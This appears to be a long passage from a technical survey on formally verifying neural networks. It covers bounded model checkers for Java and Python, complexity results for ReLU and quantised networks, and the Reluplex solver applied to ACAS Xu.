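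When the program throws an exception, JBMC records it in a global variable, and conditional jumps carry it up through the calling methods until one catches it. If none does, JBMC reports an uncaught exception. This also covers array errors, because reading `w[2]` from a two-element array always throws an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` in Java, whereas in C the error may go unnoticed.

JBMC has a separate solver for strings. The Java expression `s.substring(5)` becomes the rule that, for every position $i$, character $i$ of the result equals character $i+5$ of `s`. The string solver first applies the rule at only a few positions and gives the resulting formula to the SAT solver. If that formula is unsatisfiable, so is the full problem, because leaving out positions only makes the formula easier to satisfy. If it is satisfiable, the string solver checks the proposed strings against the full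 rule and adds positions where necessary. Neural network code has little use for the string solver unless it reads weights from text.

JBMC also needs a model of the Java library. Brenguier and colleagues introduce theirs as "exact" but later call it "quite incomplete". It covers the most common classes of `java.lang` and a few from `java.util`. When a program calls a library method that has no model, JBMC prints a warning and treats the return value as arbitrary. The possible values then include the real one, so the usual result is a false alarm rather than a missed bug.

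JBMC reports "verification successful" when it finds no violation up to the user's loop bound, so the result is a proof only if the bound is large enough. JBMC has no equivalent of k-induction, and Brenguier and colleagues say it can fully verify only bounded programs. These include feed-forward networks but not controllers that run indefinitely.

### A neuron in Java

The neuron from the C pipeline could look like this in Java. The code is an illustration, not a published test:

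```java
import org.cprover.CProver;

public class NeuronHarness {
    static final float[] W = {0.3f, 0.3f};

    static float neuron(float[] x) {
        float s = 0.0f;
        for (int i = 0; i < W.length; i++)
            s = s + W[i] * x[i];
        s = s - 0.55f;
        return s > 0.0f ? s : 0.0f;
    }

    public static void main(String[] args) {
        float[] x = new float[2];
        x[0] = CProver.nondetFloat();
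        x[1] = CProver.nondetFloat();
        CProver.assume(x[0] >= 0.95f && x[0] <= 1.0f);
        CProver.assume(x[1] >= 0.95f && x[1] <= 1.0f);
        assert neuron(x) > 0.0f;
    }
}
```

The class `CProver`, from a small library that comes with JBMC, provides the arbitrary values and the assumptions. The `assert` statement is ordinary Java.

Both arrays are heap objects that the program accesses through references. A reference can be null, and two references can point to the same array. The keyword `final` prevents the program from assigning another array to `W`, but not from overwriting the weights in it. JBMC therefore has to establish from the code that the weights are still 0.3 when the neuron reads them.

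The harness also fixes the length of `x`. JBMC can start from any method, so a user could skip `main` and check `neuron` directly, with an arbitrary array as input. In a binary search example from Brenguier and colleagues, JBMC first finds that the method fails on a null array and, after the programmer fixes that, finds that it fails on an empty one. The neuron would fail in the same two ways. These counterexamples are legitimate but have nothing to do with the weights, so a user who wants to verify the network needs a harness to exclude them.

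Rounding is more predictable in Java than in C. Since Java 17, every operation on `float` and `double` must follow IEEE 754 strictly. Earlier versions let the JVM use a wider exponent range for intermediate results, which could change the outcome near overflow or underflow. The JVM also can't reorder the additions in a dot product to make it faster. So the hand calculation for the C neuron also applies here, and JBMC should find that the property holds. That result would be valid on any JVM that follows the standard, whereas a result about C code depends on the implementation.

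Java has two versions of the exponential function, which sigmoid and softmax layers need. `StrictMath.exp` must return the same bits as the reference library fdlibm on every JVM. `Math.exp` may differ from the exact result by up to one unit in the last place, so two JVMs can return different final bits. As with `tanhf` in C, a proof based on one implementation of `Math.exp` may not hold for another.

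It is also unclear what code JBMC would analyse for a call to `Math.exp`. Its library models build on OpenJDK 8, where `Math.exp` calls `StrictMath.exp`, a native method compiled from C. JBMC doesn't support native methods. If it treats the result as arbitrary, the solver can set $e^{-s} = -3$, and the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$ comes out as −0.5, although a sigmoid is never negative. Manino and colleagues describe the same weakness in verifiers for C, which often leave out mathematical functions even when they support the rest of the standard library. One workaround is to supply a Java implementation of the exponential, which JBMC could unwind like any other method. OpenJDK has included one since Java 9.

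Native code is a much bigger obstacle for the frameworks people use in practice. Deeplearning4j, a well-known neural network library for Java, does its array arithmetic in C++, which it calls through the Java Native Interface. JBMC would treat the C++ code as an unknown function that returns arbitrary numbers, so almost any property of the network's output would appear to fail. JBMC also doesn't support reflection, which lets a program inspect and modify itself at runtime. For JBMC to check a network, it has to be written with plain Java loops and have its weights in the code.

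### The evidence on JBMC

No published study appears to apply JBMC to a neural network or any other machine-learning code. The evidence concerns ordinary Java programs. Cordeiro, Kesseli and colleagues (2018) report in *JBMC*, the first paper on the tool, that it correctly verified a set of Java benchmarks from the literature and was competitive with two other Java verifiers. In the Java track of the software verification competition, JBMC won gold in 2019 and silver in 2020. The competition results are the stronger evidence because JBMC's developers did not run the competition, but these results are several years old.

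There are indirect reasons to expect that JBMC could handle a small network. Brenguier and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among its strengths. It also shares its engine with CBMC, which did almost exactly as well as ESBMC on floating-point C programs in the experiment by Gadelha and colleagues. But it's hard to say how large a Java network could get before JBMC runs out of time or memory. In *Modular Verification of JML Contracts Using Bounded Model Checking*, Beckert, Kirsten and colleagues also list floating-point arithmetic among the main things that limit how well JBMC scales.

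JBMC can check that two versions of a method return the same result, which could be useful for networks even without a formal safety property. Brenguier and colleagues take two versions of a method that computes the absolute value of a signal, from two releases of a medical device's software. Their harness calls both with the same arbitrary integer and asserts that the results are equal, and JBMC proves that they are. A developer who has optimized a network's code could compare it with the original in the same way. If the optimization changes the order of the additions, the two versions may differ by a rounding error, and the assertion would have to allow for that.

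Equivalent versions can both be wrong. The smallest signed 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648, and its absolute value doesn't fit into 32 bits. Both versions of the method negate the number before converting it to a wider type, so both return −2,147,483,648 as its absolute value.

### Contracts for larger programs

JBMC normally copies the body of a method into every place that calls it, so the formula grows with the whole program. JJBMC, a prototype by Beckert and colleagues, makes it possible to check methods one at a time. The user describes each method with a contract in the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation that lives in Java comments. For the neuron, a contract might be:

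```java
/*@ requires x.length == 2
  @   && 0.95f <= x[0] && x[0] <= 1.0f
  @   && 0.95f <= x[1] && x[1] <= 1.0f;
  @ ensures \result > 0.0f;
  @*/
```

JJBMC turns the contract into code that JBMC can process. To check the method itself, it assumes the `requires` condition, runs the body and asserts the `ensures` condition. To check a method that calls the neuron, it asserts the `requires` condition, replaces the neuron's body with an arbitrary result and assumes the `ensures` condition, so this check contains none of the neuron's arithmetic.

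In principle, this would let someone verify a deep network layer by layer, with one contract per layer, but it is hard to find contracts that are precise enough. For example, the toy network for the absolute value of $x$ computes $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$. For inputs between −1 and 1, an obvious contract for the first layer is that each hidden node lies between 0 and 1. From this contract alone, JBMC can only conclude that the output is at most 2. To prove the true bound of 1, it would need a contract that also includes the condition that at least one of the two nodes is always zero. Such relationships are much harder to write down for a layer with hundreds of nodes.

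JJBMC can replace loops in a similar way. The user supplies an invariant, and JJBMC checks that it holds before the loop and that a single pass from any state satisfying the invariant preserves it. This covers any number of iterations, which JBMC alone cannot do.

Beckert and colleagues tested JJBMC on Java examples that come with KeY, another verification tool, and on a few programs of their own. With at most five loop iterations and five array elements, JBMC completed every task within a few seconds. One program counts the bits set to 1 in an array of integers, and its contract requires the count to be at most 32 times the array's length. JBMC verified this for arrays of up to five elements, but the contract can fail for arrays of 67,108,864 elements or more, because 32 times the length overflows an `int`. Small bounds are less of a concern for a trained network, whose arrays have known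 lengths, but a limit of five elements per array would be too small to check much of the network.

Beckert and colleagues describe no numerical programs in detail. They mention first experiments on the stability of floating-point operations such as addition, a property loosely related to robustness, but give no results. JJBMC also doesn't support `break`, `continue`, caught exceptions or inheritance. They proved their translation correct only for a simple model language, not for Java as a whole.

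### ESBMC-Jimple

ESBMC has its own route to JVM languages. Bytecode is awkward to analyse because it computes on a stack: an instruction such as "multiply" takes its operands from the top of the stack, and the verifier has to keep track of what is there. ESBMC therefore uses Soot, a framework that converts bytecode to a simpler language called Jimple. Jimple has no stack, and each instruction has at most three operands. The main line of the neuron's loop would look roughly like this:

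```
t1 = w[i]
t2 = x[i]
t3 = t1 * t2
s  = s + t3
```

*ESBMC-Jimple* (Menezes, Moura and colleagues, 2022) describes how ESBMC translates Jimple into a GOTO program. Each class becomes a C-like structure holding an object's fields, and each method becomes a function with the object as an extra argument. ESBMC can then apply all its usual techniques, including k-induction. The 2022 version did not yet support `try` and `catch`, and it ignored garbage collection by assuming that objects stay in memory permanently.

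They compared ESBMC-Jimple with JBMC on 21 small programs in Kotlin, a language that compiles to the same bytecode as Java:

| Programs | Number | JBMC | ESBMC-Jimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow or underflow | 4 | missed all | found all |
| Division by zero | 2 | found all | found all |
| Array index out of bounds | 4 | found all | found all |
| Failing assertion | 6 | found all, without a counterexample | found all |
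| No violation | 5 | reported a violation in all | found none |

JBMC gave the correct verdict on 12 of the 21 programs (57%), and ESBMC-Jimple on all 21. JBMC supported its verdict with a counterexample for only six of the 16 programs with real violations. JBMC was about five times faster, taking 3.6 seconds in total compared with 18.9 for ESBMC-Jimple.

This is weak evidence that ESBMC-Jimple is the better tool for Java. JBMC's developers did not design it for Kotlin, whose programs rely on a separate library that JBMC has no model of. Menezes and colleagues did model parts of that library for ESBMC-Jimple, choosing them according to what the 21 programs needed. The missed overflows are puzzling, since Brenguier and colleagues list arithmetic overflow among the errors that JBMC can detect. The cause may have been JBMC's settings. Menezes and colleagues give the option that turns on overflow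 checks in ESBMC but no command line for JBMC.

Dantas and colleagues write that the Jimple route lets ESBMC handle Java, Scala and Groovy as well as Kotlin. That follows from the design, but the published tests cover only Kotlin and don't include a neural network. Soot, like JBMC, also can't process native code.

### ESBMC-Python

Python is the most important language for neural networks and the hardest of the three to translate. Every C variable has a type fixed at compile time, and the solver needs that type to apply the right arithmetic, such as integer or floating-point. A Python variable can hold an integer and later a list.

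ESBMC-Python, published in 2024, has to work out the types of variables itself. According to ESBMC's *Overview* of the Python front end, it first uses Python's own parser to turn the program into a syntax tree, then attaches a type to each variable. It uses the programmer's annotation if there is one, as in `x: int = 10`. Otherwise it infers the type from constants, from variables whose types it has already determined, from arithmetic expressions, or from the class of an object. A final stage builds the program representation that the rest of ESBMC uses. Dantas and colleagues add that Python objects become C structures with a tag for their type, and that ESBMC rejects or over-approximates the paths on which a type remains ambiguous.

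An example in the README of ESBMC illustrates how much depends on the annotations. The program declares two variables as `int` but sets both of them with `random.random()`, which returns a `float` between 0 and 1. ESBMC reports a division by zero, with a counterexample in which the two random values are about $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ and $3.5 \times 10^{-77}$. It evidently converts both to the declared type, which turns them into 0. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, so both variables would keep their tiny non-zero values, and the program would take the other branch and finish normally. (It does fail if both calls return exactly 0.)

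A neuron written in basic Python seems to be within ESBMC's range. Here is another illustration:

```python
import random

def neuron(x1: float, x2: float) -> float:
    w: list[float] = [0.3, 0.3]
    x: list[float] = [x1, x2]
    s: float = 0.0
    for i in range(2):
        s = s + w[i] * x[i]
    return max(0.0, s - 0.55)

a: float = random.uniform(0.95, 1.0)
b: float = random.uniform(0.95, 1.0)
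assert neuron(a, b) > 0.0
```

When Python runs this file, it tests the neuron on one random pair of inputs. ESBMC models `random.uniform` as an arbitrary number within the given range, so it checks every pair in that range. ESBMC's *Supported Features* also include classes, nested lists, and the functions `exp` and `tanh` from Python's `math` module. The user has to raise the loop bound, which is 1 by default according to ESBMC's *Usage* page.

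Hardly anyone writes networks this way, because Python loops are slow. They use libraries such as NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow, which do the arithmetic in compiled code. ESBMC's support for NumPy was still rudimentary in its documentation of May 2026. ESBMC's *Limitations* include the following:

- ESBMC treats NumPy arrays as plain Python lists. It doesn't support array shapes, number formats, indexing such as `a[i, j]`, or broadcasting, which is how NumPy combines arrays of different shapes.
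- It doesn't support general matrix operations.
- Some mathematical functions, including `np.sin` and `np.sqrt`, return a constant instead of the real result. The documentation describes them as suitable only for testing type inference.

The constants are more dangerous than JBMC's arbitrary values. Many networks contain normalization layers, which divide by a square root. If `np.sqrt` always returns the same number, ESBMC checks a different function from the one in the program, and it could report an unsafe network as safe.

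The documentation doesn't list PyTorch or TensorFlow among the supported features. ESBMC-Python's main published success is outside neural networks. Dantas and colleagues report that it found previously unknown bugs in the Python specification of Ethereum's consensus protocol, which is mostly ordinary program logic.

Someone who wants to check a PyTorch network could rewrite it in basic Python, but the two versions would round differently because Python's `float` has double precision and PyTorch uses single precision by default. Converting the network to C with a tool such as onnx2c, or keras2c for Keras networks, is more practical. C code can keep the single-precision format, and ESBMC's support for C is far more mature than its support for Python. ESBMC also has an extension for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming graphics processors.

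## What complexity theory says about verifying networks

Checking a ReLU network can take a very long time however well the tool is built, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. For example, SAT is in NP because an assignment that satisfies the formula is a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, although an algorithm for one would make all of them solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

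Given a ReLU network with rational weights and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies the input constraints produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. As before, the output constraints describe a failure, so "yes" means that a counterexample exists. If the output can fail in several ways, each is checked separately.

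### Guessing which ReLUs are active

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. To show that it is in NP, they used a counterexample as the certificate, which a verifier checks by running the network on that input and testing the constraints. But the input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no bound on the number of digits, so it might be too long for a polynomial-time check to read. Sälzer and Lange repaired this gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

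Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead uses one bit per ReLU to record whether it is active. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, the constraints are $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$ if it is marked active, and $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$ otherwise. These constraints are all linear, so the whole network becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

The toy network computes the absolute value of $x$ for inputs between −1 and 1, so the property that its output is at most 0.5 is false. One certificate of this marks $h_1$ as active and $h_2$ as inactive, which reduces the constraints to $x \ge 0$, $y = x$ and $-1 \le x \le 1$. The largest possible $y$ is then 1, which is above 0.5, so a counterexample exists.

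This also closes the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so if a counterexample exists, a short one exists too.

The proof also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs, $k$, stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Such a network has $2^k$ patterns of activity, and a verifier can solve one linear program for each.

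Certificates of this kind exist only for unsafe networks. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that every safe network has, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

### Turning a SAT formula into a network

Researchers prove that verifying networks is hard by translating SAT formulas into networks, so that any fast verifier would also be a fast SAT solver. The version below comes from Manino and colleagues, who use such networks as test programs because they can generate formulas that they already know to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

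Consider the formula made of all four two-literal clauses over $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$$

Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. (The hardness proof needs clauses with three literals, because SAT is easy when no clause has more than two, but the encoding is the same.)

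Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that $\lnot x$ becomes $1 - x$. Each clause gets a neuron that adds up its literals, subtracts the sum from 1 and applies ReLU. The neuron outputs 0 if at least one literal is true, and 1 if all are false:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) \\
c_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \\
c_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \\
c_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)
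\end{aligned}
$$

The output is $y_1 = 1 - (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$, which equals 1 exactly when no neuron detects a violated clause.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The encoding works for the four 0/1 assignments but fails at (0.5, 0.5), where $y_1 = 1$ even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Setting every input to 0.5 gives the same output for any formula whose clauses each have at least two literals, because the literals in each clause add up to at least 1 and its neuron outputs 0. Without some way to exclude fractions, the verifier would return "satisfiable" for every such formula.

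Linear input constraints can't exclude them, because any set of linear constraints that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between. The network has to do it. Manino and colleagues require, for each input between 0 and 1, that

$$x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$$

If $x \le 0.5$, the ReLU outputs 0 and the left side is $x$, which is zero only at $x = 0$. If $x > 0.5$, the left side is $1 - x$, which is zero only at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$, the left side is 0.5, so the false solution disappears.

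The left side is never negative for inputs between 0 and 1, so the network can sum these expressions over all its inputs and return the total as a second output, $y_2$. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network needs $m + 2n$ hidden neurons, which is 8 in the example. The translation therefore takes polynomial time, so verification is at least as hard as SAT.

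The 2017 proof used a different condition:

$$\text{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon) \le \epsilon$$

for a very small $\epsilon$. Katz and colleagues claimed that it forces $x$ to be within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues point out that it holds for every $x$ between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the left side is 0 at $x = 0.5$ and never exceeds 0.1, so the condition excludes nothing.

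Sälzer and Lange had already found this error in 2021 and supplied a full proof of the theorem, which was correct despite the error. Their condition amounts to $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}| = \tfrac{1}{2}$, with two ReLUs computing the absolute value. They also say that Katz and colleagues repaired the condition in an extended version of their own paper.

One might hope that simple networks are easier to check. In a journal version with further results, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer, one output, and constraints that only bound individual variables. For the four clauses above, their network computes

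$$y = |x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}| + |x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}| - (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

and the question is whether $y$ can equal 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The two absolute values add up to 1 only when both inputs are 0 or 1, and then one clause neuron subtracts 1 again. Simple weights don't help either. With a few more layers, the problem is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

### Numbers of limited width

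These proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas ESBMC checks programs that round. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) argued in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that rounding makes verification harder. They proved that checking a fixed-point network exactly, bit by bit, is PSPACE-hard if the specification uses bit-vector logic. Such a specification treats each output as a string of bits, which it can compare and combine using bitwise AND, OR and NOT. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

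The proof starts from Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there exists", a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A small example is

$$\forall u \; \exists v: \; (u \lor v) \land (\lnot u \lor \lnot v)$$

which is true, since $v$ can always be the opposite of $u$. A truth table for $v$ demonstrates this: $v$ is 1 when $u$ is 0, and 0 when $u$ is 1. Store the table as the two-bit word 10, and let the word 01 hold the two values of $u$. The bitwise expression `(u | v) & (~u | ~v)` then evaluates the formula for both values of $u$ at once. Its result is 11, so the formula holds in both cases. In the reduction, the network generates the word for $u$, the word for $v$ comes from an unknown input, and the specification contains the bitwise expression. Searching for a suitable input means searching for a truth table.

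With $k$ "for all" variables, the table can have $2^k$ entries, so the network has to compute with numbers $2^k$ bits wide. Henzinger and colleagues can allow this because they include the width in the problem and write it in binary. A width of $2^{40}$, about a trillion bits, takes only 41 digits to write down. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the complete construction, which uses bit-shifts and additions to build the constant words and to copy shorter truth tables until they fill a word.

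No real network uses such numbers. An 8-bit word can hold a truth table over only three "for all" variables. So the theorem doesn't show that 8-bit networks, or programs that use `float`, are harder to check than networks over the rationals.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, a preprint from May, separate the cases. They define three classes of network:

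- A rational network has rational weights and computes exactly.
- A quantised network has weights that are already in a fixed-point or floating-point format, and it rounds every operation to that format.
- A dynamically quantised network has rational weights and comes with a separate description of the format in which to run it. The width is a number written in binary, so it can be exponentially larger than the description of the network.

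They combine these classes with linear specifications and bit-vector specifications:

| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | not considered |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
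| Dynamically quantised, floating-point in general | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Katz and colleagues' simple argument for membership in NP works as it stands for quantised networks. Every stored weight has the full width of the format, so an input of the same width can't be much longer than the description of the network. So one can guess the input, run the network and check the result, whichever kind of specification is used. The SAT encoding used to prove hardness also carries over, because it only needs the constants 0, ½ and 1, which the format can represent exactly.

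For the PSPACE results, Alsmann and colleagues build an automaton that reads the enormous numbers one bit at a time. It stores the current position, the carries and which ReLUs are active, but never an entire number, so polynomial memory is enough. Floating-point addition is harder because the computer must first shift one number by the difference between the two exponents, and the automaton has to store all the bits in between. If the exponent width is constant, as it is between the 16-bit format bfloat16 and ordinary single precision, the number of these bits is bounded. If not, it can be exponential. The problem is then known to be in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, but its exact complexity is open.

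The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when bit-vector specifications are combined with a width that can be exponentially large. The table in Alsmann and colleagues' paper shows that neither is enough alone. Quantised networks with bit-vector specifications are still in NP, and so are dynamically quantised networks, which have variable width, with linear specifications. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantised network, because satisfiability of the bit-vector formulas alone is in NP. In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language and say that quantisation is not the cause, which contradicts their own table.

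This conclusion is less secure for dynamically quantised networks with linear specifications. Alsmann and colleagues must show that a short counterexample exists even though the format allows exponentially long ones. Their brief proof relies on the theorem about short solutions to linear programs, which assumes exact arithmetic, and they don't explain why it still applies when the network rounds after every operation. If this step fails, variable width might be a source of hardness on its own.

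The row for quantised networks is the relevant one for ESBMC. A `float` in a C program has 32 bits, and the program's assertions can refer to individual bits. Checking a feed-forward network in this form is NP-complete. For such programs, the complexity classes provide no evidence for the 2025 suggestion by Manino and colleagues that network verifiers might be solving a fundamentally easier problem than software verifiers. Finite precision even has an advantage with functions such as tanh, which Sälzer and Lange's theorem does not cover because it applies only to piecewise linear activation functions. A program's `tanhf` is ordinary code that finishes quickly, so one can still check a guessed input by running the network.

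### What this implies about running times

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, or even on every ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Better engineering can let a tool verify more networks quickly, but not all of them. A tool that always finishes quickly must sometimes return "unknown" or a wrong answer.

The theorems don't show how often hard cases occur. The proofs use networks built to encode SAT formulas, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. The input range can also determine whether many ReLUs are active before the search begins. In the toy network, if $x$ lies between 0.2 and 1, then $h_1$ is always active and $h_2$ is always inactive, so one linear program is enough. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has $2^{300}$ patterns of activity, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues still verified properties of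 these networks because their solver didn't have to consider most of the patterns.

Two NP-complete problems can also differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead compared to existing real-valued solvers". This claim is stronger than what they proved. Each NP-complete problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time, but the translation can make the problem much larger, and the solver's running time may grow exponentially with the problem's size.

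Finite precision also makes verification hard for networks with few ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify. Suppose the number format has no fractional bits. An input between 0 and 1 must then be either 0 or 1, and a clause such as $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ becomes the linear constraint $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 1$. The input constraints alone can express any SAT formula, so the problem is NP-hard even if the network has no ReLUs.

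The neuron from the C example has one ReLU, so over the rationals two linear programs are enough to check any linear property. In single precision, each input has 838,862 possible values between 0.95 and 1, or about 700 billion pairs. Because of rounding, a solver can't rely on an exact linear program to check all the pairs at once, though it doesn't try them one by one either.

Henzinger and colleagues suggested that their theorem partly explains why tools for quantised networks lag behind. But their experiments tested the robustness of networks with 6-bit numbers, which involved neither the exponential width nor the full bit-vector logic. They made those checks up to three orders of magnitude faster by simplifying the formulas they gave to the solver, which did not change the complexity of the problem.

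## SMT solvers built for ReLU networks over the real numbers

Network verification is NP-complete. A general SMT solver treats each ReLU as a disjunction between its active and inactive cases, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ separate linear problems. Katz and colleagues report that these solvers come close to this worst case on real networks, so the approach works only for very small ones.

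"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, on eight queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Each query asked whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and in every case it could. CVC4 and Z3 answered none of them. Yices answered two in under a minute, and MathSAT answered the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi answered three within a second each but, according to its logs, timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

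Some of that gap arises because the SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions, which is usually at least ten times slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. Since every query had a solution, the test compares how quickly the tools find counterexamples, not how well they prove properties.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, which solves systems of linear equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. Simplex starts with an assignment that may violate some bounds and repairs one violation at a time. Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, $z$ for its input and $h$ for its output, and allows their values to violate $h = \max(0, z)$ until it repairs them.

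Katz and colleagues illustrate this with equations that define the toy network from earlier, $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. (They describe the network as returning its input unchanged, which is true only if the input isn't negative.) Their query asks for an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $y$ between 0.5 and 1. With $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$ as the inputs of the two ReLUs, the search goes like this:

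| Repair | $x$ | $z_1$ | $h_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$, then $h_1$ to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $h_1 \ne \text{ReLU}(z_1)$ |
| Raise $z_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z_1 \ne x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z_2 \ne -x$ |
| Lower $z_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

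Reluplex represents the difference between the two sides of each equation as an extra variable that must equal zero, so it can fix a violated equation the same way it fixes any other violated bound. It finds the solution $x = 0.5$ without deciding in advance whether either neuron is active.

Repairs can't settle every query. To check that $y$ is at most 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, for example, the solver looks for $y > 1$. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can exceed 1, so both would have to be positive. Repairing the first ReLU pushes $x$ above zero and repairing the second pushes it below, so the search goes back and forth. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, a number that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

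Before the split, interval arithmetic shows only that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. If the first neuron is active, $x \ge 0$, so $z_2 \le 0$ and $h_2 = 0$. That leaves $y = x \le 1$, a contradiction. The inactive case is symmetric, with $y = -x \le 1$. One split is enough for both neurons because the new bound on $x$ also fixes the state of the second.

The same effect is much larger in bigger networks. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

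### The ACAS Xu results of 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The head-on rule, that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching, held for all 42 networks they tested it on, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. A property about distant, slower intruders was harder to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days and timed out on the other four. Those 41 proofs required 1.5 million splits, about 37,000 per network.

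Not every property held. One requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Another counterexample took 11 hours to find and confirmed a discrepancy with the original lookup table that simulations had already revealed. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network.

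They also tested robustness at five points of one network. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the region around the point. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Checking global robustness, which involves comparing two copies of the network over all inputs at once, was feasible only for small networks.

These networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier methods had verified. But verifying a network of 300 neurons still took hours or days, and most of the improvement since then has come from better bounds.

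### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Interval arithmetic gives a poor bound for the toy network because it forgets that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $x$ between −1 and 1, the upper lines are

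$$h_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1), \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x)$$

and their sum is exactly 1. So linear bounds prove $y \le 1$ without any split.

They are not always this good. Suppose the network computed $w = h_1 - h_2$ instead, which always equals $x$. The upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$ give

$$w - x \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) + \alpha x - x$$

With the best slope, $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the right side is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $x$, so linear bounds can't rule out that the output exceeds the input by up to 0.5. Splitting on the sign of $x$ makes each ReLU linear and closes the gap.

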